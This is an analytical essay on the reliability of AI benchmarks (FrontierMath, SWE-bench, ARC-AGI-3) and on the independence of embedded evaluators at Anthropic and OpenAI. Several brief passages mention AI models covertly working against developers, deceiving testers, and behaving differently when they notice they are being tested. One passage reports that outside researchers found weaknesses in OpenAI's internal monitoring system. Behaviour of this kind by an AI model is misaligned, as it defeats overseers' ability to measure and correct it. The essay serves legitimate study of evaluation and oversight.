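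One way to prevent this is to keep the tasks secret. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected from expert mathematicians and announced in November 2024. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, a new version of Epoch AI's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The following month a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

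Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied in the comments that a contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could publish results for any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work, and to publish this information without being asked. FrontierMath's web page now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

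Withholding 50 solutions was only a partial remedy. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had never seen. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this would not happen, because OpenAI would own the problem statements. A company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. Fifty problems are also too few to reveal a modest advantage. By luck alone, a model that can solve 25% of such problems might solve about 14% to 38% of a set that size.

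A promise not to train on the problems doesn't fully remove the advantage of having access to them either. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that a company with the problems can test many experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score. The company could then fit its models to the benchmark without training any of them on the problems.

### The wrong answers in FrontierMath

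Many FrontierMath problems also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, it put the figure at 42% in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator Backlist.

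These errors have no obvious connection with OpenAI's money. A mathematician can make a mistake in a long calculation whoever is paying, and a wrong answer in the key denies a point to every model that solves the problem correctly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Fable 5, rather than an OpenAI model, led the table when the corrected version came out. Correcting the answers also did nothing about OpenAI's access. A benchmark can have wrong answers without any conflict of interest, and correct answers do not rule out an unfair advantage for one company.

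The errors might also help answer the question about access. A model that works out a problem itself should rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, unless the mistake is very easy to make. If one company's models matched the wrong answers much more often than its competitors' models did, that would suggest its models had access to the key.

FrontierMath's secrecy may also help explain why its errors stayed in the benchmark for about a year and a half. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email one another about the problems. This kept the answers off the internet, but it also kept out people who might have noticed that some of them were wrong. SWE-bench's tasks are public, so anyone can audit them, but models can also learn the answers.

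### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. A model takes the test through a harness, software that shows it the puzzle, passes on its moves, and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness that had features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

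ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness isn't built around any one company's models. A large difference in scores between two models tested with the same software probably comes from the models, but if each is tested with its own developer's software, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the software.

Both scores are facts about how Astra did under stated conditions. Nothing about the puzzles determines which one belongs in a ranking, so the choice is a convention, but it has to suit a purpose. A race organiser looking for the strongest cyclist might put everyone on the same kind of bicycle, while a courier firm that only wants fast deliveries should let riders bring their own. Similarly, 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and 99.9% is better for judging whether any existing system can solve these puzzles.

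In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2026) takes up Cartwright and colleagues' idea that a tool is reliable only for a particular purpose. She borrows an inflation example from the philosopher Julian Reiss. One price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Another tracks how much money shoppers need to stay as well off as before, allowing for the fact that they buy more chicken when beef gets expensive. Lee thinks that the second is more suitable for updating state benefits and that the first may be better for estimating basic living costs. It would be a mistake to ask which index gives the true rate of inflation.

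People who have chosen a test's purpose can still adopt a convention that serves it poorly. Identical bicycles are a poor test of strength if they fit only riders of average height, and a neutral harness may likewise suit some models better than others. Brand and Denain found that DeepSeek's R1 model solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their software, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. When Epoch AI upgraded its own harness in February 2026 and retested important models, the models did significantly better. So a critic could accept ARC Prize's aim of comparing models and still show by experiment that the Standard harness puts some of them at a disadvantage.

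### Were the tests reliable until the audits?

A test is not reliable just because experts agree to use it. If it were, SWE-bench Verified would have been reliable throughout 2025 and unreliable a few months later, although nobody had changed the tasks. The line that loads `get_annotation` was there all along, and it made correct fixes fail whether or not anyone had noticed.

Rorty allowed people to say that a belief is fully justified but perhaps not true, and he could say something similar about reliability. Developers in 2025 had good reasons to rely on SWE-bench Verified, since three people had reviewed every task and Epoch AI had looked for errors. Developers changed their minds after a wider group of critics examined it more carefully. On this account, agreement is still a sound standard, but the agreement of 2025 had not yet met enough criticism. Rorty could add that agreement about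 these tests was always less free than it looked. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro didn't answer a critic who had audited every task, and mathematicians helped to build FrontierMath without knowing who would own it. Someone who followed Rorty's advice and asked who was able to object would have had grounds for suspicion before any company published an audit.

A realist replies that the critics persuaded people because the faults they found were already there. This explains why the LessWrong author and OpenAI's engineers found the same kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro months apart. Rorty eventually conceded that true statements get things right, so he could agree that the faults were real, but he would still resist using their reality to explain the new agreement. The realist seems to have the better argument. If the tests had been sound, the same people could have examined them just as freely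 and carefully, and would probably have agreed that they were sound.

The realist's argument is strongest for FrontierMath, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong even before anyone checks it. It is a little weaker for SWE-bench Pro, where whether a task is broken depends partly on how much a competent programmer should be able to infer from the surrounding code. Programmers' shared habits help determine that standard, and OpenAI's two groups of reviewers applied it differently, with one judging 200 tasks broken and the other 249. The dispute over the two ARC-AGI-3 scores is about what the ranking is for, so there was no hidden error to find.

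Judging reliability relative to a purpose also better explains when SWE-bench Verified stopped being reliable. It had about 418 sound tasks from the beginning. Two models that passed 150 and 200 tasks could differ on hundreds of sound ones, so the test could easily tell them apart despite its flaws. A model that scores 80.9% passes about 405 tasks. If these are all sound, only about 13 sound tasks remain for a better model to pass. The test therefore became a poor way to rank the best models as they improved, and this would have happened at the same time even if OpenAI had never audited it.

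### From fixing bugs to "coding ability"

Lee warns against "inference by false ascent", the mistake of taking a measure with a narrow purpose, describing it more abstractly, and then using it for other purposes that the abstract description seems to cover. The journal impact factor, for example, began as a way for librarians to decide which journals to buy. People came to see it as a measure of "scientific impact", and some then used it to judge individual articles and their authors.

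Lee's main example is a set of AI models that predict whether psychology studies will replicate. Their designers trained them on the verdicts of the researchers who repeated the studies, who judged 39% of the replications successful. But when the original and new data are combined, 68% of the original effects hold up. The designers said their tool predicts "replicability" in general and suggested that it could improve confidence in findings. Lee objects that the combined data are a better guide to how much confidence a finding deserves, so a tool can predict the researchers' verdicts well and still be unsuitable for that purpose.

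She is writing about AI tools that assess research, but SWE-bench fits the pattern twice. Pylint's tests worked well for their original purpose, checking one programmer's fix, but became unfair when SWE-bench's creators reused them to grade other people's fixes. Developers then used the benchmark as a measure of autonomous software engineering, and OpenAI used it to track that ability under its safety framework. Yet Brand and Denain report that an experienced engineer could do about 90% of the tasks in less than an hour, and that almost half of them come from one program, Django. A high score is good evidence that a model can make small repairs to well-known Python programs but, like METR's time horizon, a poor guide to how many programmers a company needs.

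Experts can share all the evidence and still disagree about which purposes a test is good enough for, so asking what a test is for doesn't always settle a dispute. Lee therefore adds Longino's conditions for objective communities, including the requirement that people respond to criticism. She calls the combination critically engaged pragmatism, and accepts that it can't guarantee an end to every dispute. Criticism of SWE-bench Pro was public within a day of OpenAI's recommendation, but OpenAI kept the recommendation for another five months. Its July report doesn't mention the LessWrong audit. Scientific communities that meet Longino's conditions would presumably have responded faster, though Lee doesn't say how fast is fast enough, or who should pay people to check hundreds of tasks.

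### Evaluations presented as standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI companies claim the authority of standards without going through the process of setting them. In other industries, experts usually agree on a standard first, and evaluators then test products against it. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has rules for voting, balanced representation, and handling objections. AI companies tend to publish an evaluation and then talk about it as if it were an agreed standard. OpenAI, for instance, describes part of its work on child safety as "creating industry-wide standards". Abdu and Jacobs think such language makes companies look like experts on child safety or elections because they have written a test about them, and makes outside regulation seem less necessary.

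The history of SWE-bench partly supports them. Within two years, OpenAI helped create one test, told other developers to stop reporting scores on it, recommended another, and then withdrew that recommendation. It announced each decision on its own website. Its reasons for dropping both tests were good, but nobody outside the company had a vote, and no committee had to answer the person who had audited SWE-bench Pro.

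Abdu and Jacobs also quote ARC Prize as saying it "sees benchmarks as both technical tools and diplomatic levers". As with the Army Corps of Engineers, a political aim doesn't make a number wrong, and Astra's 62.7% would be the same if ARC Prize had no interest in diplomacy. But the aim is relevant to the choice of harness, because that choice depends on what the test is for, and other people may not share ARC Prize's purposes.

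Abdu and Jacobs's essay is mainly about how companies and governments talk, and it offers less evidence of how much that talk has changed what regulators do. They concede that making evaluations more like formal standards wouldn't remove the politics, since companies have influenced standards too, by funding research and sitting on committees. They want experts in the relevant harms and people affected by AI to help decide what an evaluation should measure before governments rely on it. For a coding test, this could mean consulting the programs' maintainers before publishing the tasks, rather than two years afterwards, as METR did. A full standards procedure might well be too slow. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, and a committee could easily take that long to agree on what counts as a correct fix.

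## Evaluators inside AI companies: access, payment and the right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training, question the people who build it, and see how the company uses it before others can use it. They can learn far more than the LessWrong author who audited SWE-bench Pro, but they need the company's permission for almost everything. The LessWrong author needed none because the tasks were public.

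### What the companies promised and what they have done

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise on 12 September in an essay that called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched it the same day. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

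Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

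Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a six-person METR team had started work with employee-like access. A Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

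These terms came out of a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open during the negotiations.

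In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC article, reports that OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the contracts allow.

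On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

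Many safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

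Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Transluce, one of the assessors, confirms the shortfall in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it describes its own access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. By late November, Anthropic had given one evaluator roughly the access it had promised, but OpenAI had not.

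### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

Money is the most obvious form of dependence, and the evaluators differ a lot in what they accept from AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desks. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so it could probably keep operating if it fell out with any one company. Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its new role looks a lot like contract work.

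An evaluator who takes no money may still fear losing access, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on a company's equipment feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access to it.

METR's August 2026 inquiry into an incident at OpenAI that affected the company Hugging Face shows how this works after something has gone wrong. A month earlier, METR had published an outline of the questions such inquiries should answer, the access they might need, and how investigators should share the results. It wanted investigators to read transcripts, interview employees and study training conditions. METR carried out the inquiry, described in its title as "brief", with Redwood Research and lists it as a partnership. METR took no payment, but it needed OpenAI's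 cooperation to read the company's internal records, and a company that cooperates after one incident can refuse to after the next.

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they still need access to its models, and some also depend on other institutes. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In the 2025 test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the analysis, but no document shows it running a model. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that it might have been able to repeat the test alone. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

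They also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, funding or model access it needed were at most partly independent. Twelve projects is a small sample, and the finding follows partly from their definition, which counts an evaluator as independent only if it can keep testing without a provider's consent. Still, the definition accounts for dependence on that consent, which a list of payments would miss.

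Evaluators also need enough time to catch rare behavior. If a model tries to deceive its user in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator with time to examine 500 runs has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, while one with time to examine 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its team of six people four months.

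Staff ties are harder to see. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but an evaluator that wants quick approval might not send its most outspoken critic of the company. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators and AI company staff often come from the same small professional and social circles and think alike about which risks matter. If so, agreement among three evaluators may be little stronger as evidence than one evaluator's judgment.

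Evaluators and companies have argued most about who controls publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies showed METR their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. The newer contracts give evaluators more freedom. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

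Transluce has editorial control of its report, but may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, the public won't know about it, although OpenAI's executives and that committee will.

### What a report of "absent" is worth

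Here is an invented example of how dependence affects the value of a report. Before testing, a new model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous capability, such as breaking into a bank's computers. An honest evaluator uses a test that is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the capability is present. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability, and the evaluator wrongly reports "absent" for 20 of them. The other 800 lack it, and the evaluator correctly reports "absent" for 720. Only 20 of the 740 "absent" reports are wrong, so a reader who sees one should lower their estimate that the model has the capability from 20% to about 2.7%.

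Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the evaluator would report "absent" whatever the test showed, perhaps for fear of losing access. Of the 200 dangerous models, it clears 60 for this reason and another 14 because the test missed the danger. Of the 800 harmless ones, it clears 240 whatever the test showed and 504 because the test correctly found nothing. That makes 818 reports of "absent", 74 of them wrong, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous falls only to about 9%.

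An evaluator's independence affects how strong its report is as evidence, even when the report is correct. If the two evaluators both test a harmless model properly and publish identical reports, readers still have less reason to be reassured by the second report, because it might have been the same if the model had been dangerous.

The second evaluator reports "present" only when the test shows the capability, which happens for 126 dangerous models and 56 harmless ones. A report of "present" raises the chance that a model is dangerous to about 69%, the same as it would from the honest evaluator. So a reader has no reason to discount a dependent evaluator's criticism of the company it depends on, unless the evaluator also has a motive to exaggerate, as one whose donors are very worried about AI might.

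A company's control over publication can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the company invites three evaluators, who each err 10% of the time and independently of one another, and it publishes one favourable report if it gets any. If the model is dangerous, there is a 27% chance that at least one evaluator will mistakenly clear it. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance of danger, and who knows about the arrangement, should lower that estimate to about 6% after seeing the report. A reader who started with the same estimate but thinks there was only one evaluation will lower it to about 2.7%. Giving all three evaluators the right to publish would solve this, and so would a public list of every evaluation the company had arranged.

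### What METR could publish about Anthropic

The 30% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for METR or any other evaluator, but it is probably low for one that often publishes unwelcome findings. METR (2026) wrote in May that it did not think Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample and questions METR considered too weak to show much about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

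The same day, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held around fifteen interviews, and studied internal data. They took no payment but used free tokens. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

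Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could increase the danger by showing other developers how to go faster. He also said this project had begun well before the promise of embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

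McCandlish's argument about danger is serious. But Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an outsider can't tell whether a redaction protects people or the company's business.

Basic trust, as Irzik and Kurtulmus define it, requires scientists to leave out nothing important when they report a finding. METR had to leave out a great deal, but it told readers so. That is much better than omitting it silently, because readers who know about the omissions can be less confident in the estimate without thinking METR dishonest. They still depend on METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, which other specialists might well have read differently. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together.

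Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of situation in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. People can accept a chemist's statement that their water is clean without seeing her readings, because many other chemists have tested her methods. An evaluator of AI risk has to rely much more on judgement, so Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence and let others judge it too.

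Cotra seems right that reputation can't yet substitute for evidence in this field. If publishing the redacted material really would be dangerous, Anthropic could at least show it to a second evaluator chosen by someone else.

Private access can also reveal what a company chose not to emphasise. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's central estimate but sounded more certain than Anthropic was. Readers learned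 this only because an evaluator had seen both versions and could talk about the difference.

### Proposals for licensed evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to have rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. They write about independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Before testing, such a body would write down its question, its methods and the information it needs. A separate oversight body would check that the request was proportionate, and if the company refused to provide any of the information, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. A common fund would pay the evaluators, so that no company paid its own evaluators.

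They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result. An evaluator who may only pass or fail a system will feel pressure to pass it when the company withholds something. In the invented example, a frightened evaluator who could answer "we weren't able to tell" would do less harm than one who answered "absent".

Under the proposal, the company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get only a structured statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. Readers might learn less from that statement than from METR's heavily redacted post, and the public would have to rely on the oversight body to notice a bad evaluation.

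Evaluators' competence is also difficult to certify. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take, in which an examiner can send a laboratory two fingerprints known to match. For AI, an examiner could plant a flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it, but that would show only that they can find the kinds of flaws people know how to plant.

The proposal's most distinctive claim is that evaluators should serve a much wider public. Most current plans concern catastrophes. A draft bill from Anthropic, for instance, would have the government act only on an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI system would want evaluators to look for other problems. Enhanced trust requires experts to weigh errors as the public would, and that person seems unable to have it if nobody tests hiring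 software. Some contributors to the proposal belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and might gain from a wider market for it, though this doesn't make the applicant's complaint less reasonable.

Another remedy is to make evaluators disclose their working conditions. Transluce will report its own using AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Readers can use such a disclosure to decide how much to discount a report. Adan and colleagues point out that each disclosure covers only one evaluation. An evaluator may meet every condition this year without any assurance of being allowed back next year.

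### What the laws require

Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. California passed two laws in September. SB 813 lets evaluators apply for an official designation, but developers don't have to use designated evaluators. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

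The table compares these laws, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise them, with the White House accord and Anthropic's terms for METR. A dash means that such a provision appears in neither their summary nor reports of the accord.

| | Competence | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Auditors must be "competent" | – | Auditors must be "financially independent" of developers | – |
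| **California SB 813** | Designated evaluators must show expertise and documented methods | – | Designated evaluators must show independence | – |
| **California AB 1405** | Auditors must register | – | – | – |
| **White House accord** | – | – | Companies pledge to use "independent" outsiders | – |
| **Anthropic's terms for METR** | Anthropic chose METR | Similar to an employee's, with exceptions | METR takes no payment | No veto, but some redactions |

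The laws mostly cover who may evaluate, while the private agreement covers what the evaluator may see and say. An auditor in Illinois could be competent and financially independent and still learn too little to judge a model. METR can learn a great deal at Anthropic, but no law in the table requires Anthropic to keep it there. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it compared it to placing permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Because a bank can't remove its inspectors, the comparison is helpful about METR's access but misleading about its authority.

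Much will also depend on what "financially independent" means. Accountants take fees from the companies they audit, so the phrase may not rule out every payment. Accenture is a harder case because Anthropic is its business partner as well as paying it for the evaluation. A registry would help people identify auditors, but registration doesn't show that an auditor does good work.

In Connecticut's pilot scheme, a company whose system passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This encourages companies to seek evaluation, but also to look for a lenient evaluator. Two federal proposals have not passed Congress. One, a discussion draft, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Developers could then no longer intimidate honest evaluators by suing them, but people harmed after a careless evaluation couldn't sue the evaluator either. The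 other, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months, which suits a fast-moving technology better than Illinois's annual audits.

### Insiders may know more

A defender of embedded evaluation can reply that too much attention to independence will produce worse tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. An outsider who gets the finished model for a week can do little about any of this. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but some evidence supports its argument. In October, METR reported that one of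 its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found a number of new weaknesses, which they could hardly have done from outside.

The earlier example can include this advantage. Suppose an outsider is independent but errs 25% of the time because she can't see much. Her report of "absent" lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 7.7%. An insider errs only 5% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that he would report "absent" whatever he found. His report lowers the chance of danger to 3.7%, so a reader should prefer the insider. If the chance of an automatic "absent" is above about 29%, the outsider's report is more reassuring. Better access can therefore justify some loss of independence, but only up to a point, and readers can't find that point without knowing the evaluator's terms.

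Evaluators who keep their distance from a company can also know too little about it. Von Arx wants evaluators to talk to employees because employees point out what outsiders have missed. In Michigan, state auditors tried to examine software that the unemployment agency had bought from a private company. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency relied on the company for data and failed to give the auditors credible, complete and timely figures. The auditors didn't work for the company and had state authority, but they couldn't do a proper audit without the data.

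People may also mistake visible independence for competence, because anyone can check that an evaluator refuses payment but few can judge whether its tests are good. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A competent evaluator must also keep secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably ask about such incidents before giving an evaluator access to unreleased models.

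Surveys suggest that the word "independent" appeals to people. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations. In it, 56% of the Americans surveyed would entrust the development of guardrails for AI to "independent subject matter experts", and 67% had a positive impression of verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues don't give the sample size or say how Fathom chose its respondents, so it is hard to know how well the respondents represent the country. The respondents were also judging an idea rather than the behaviour of embedded evaluators, because Anthropic and OpenAI didn't promise to let any in until the following year.
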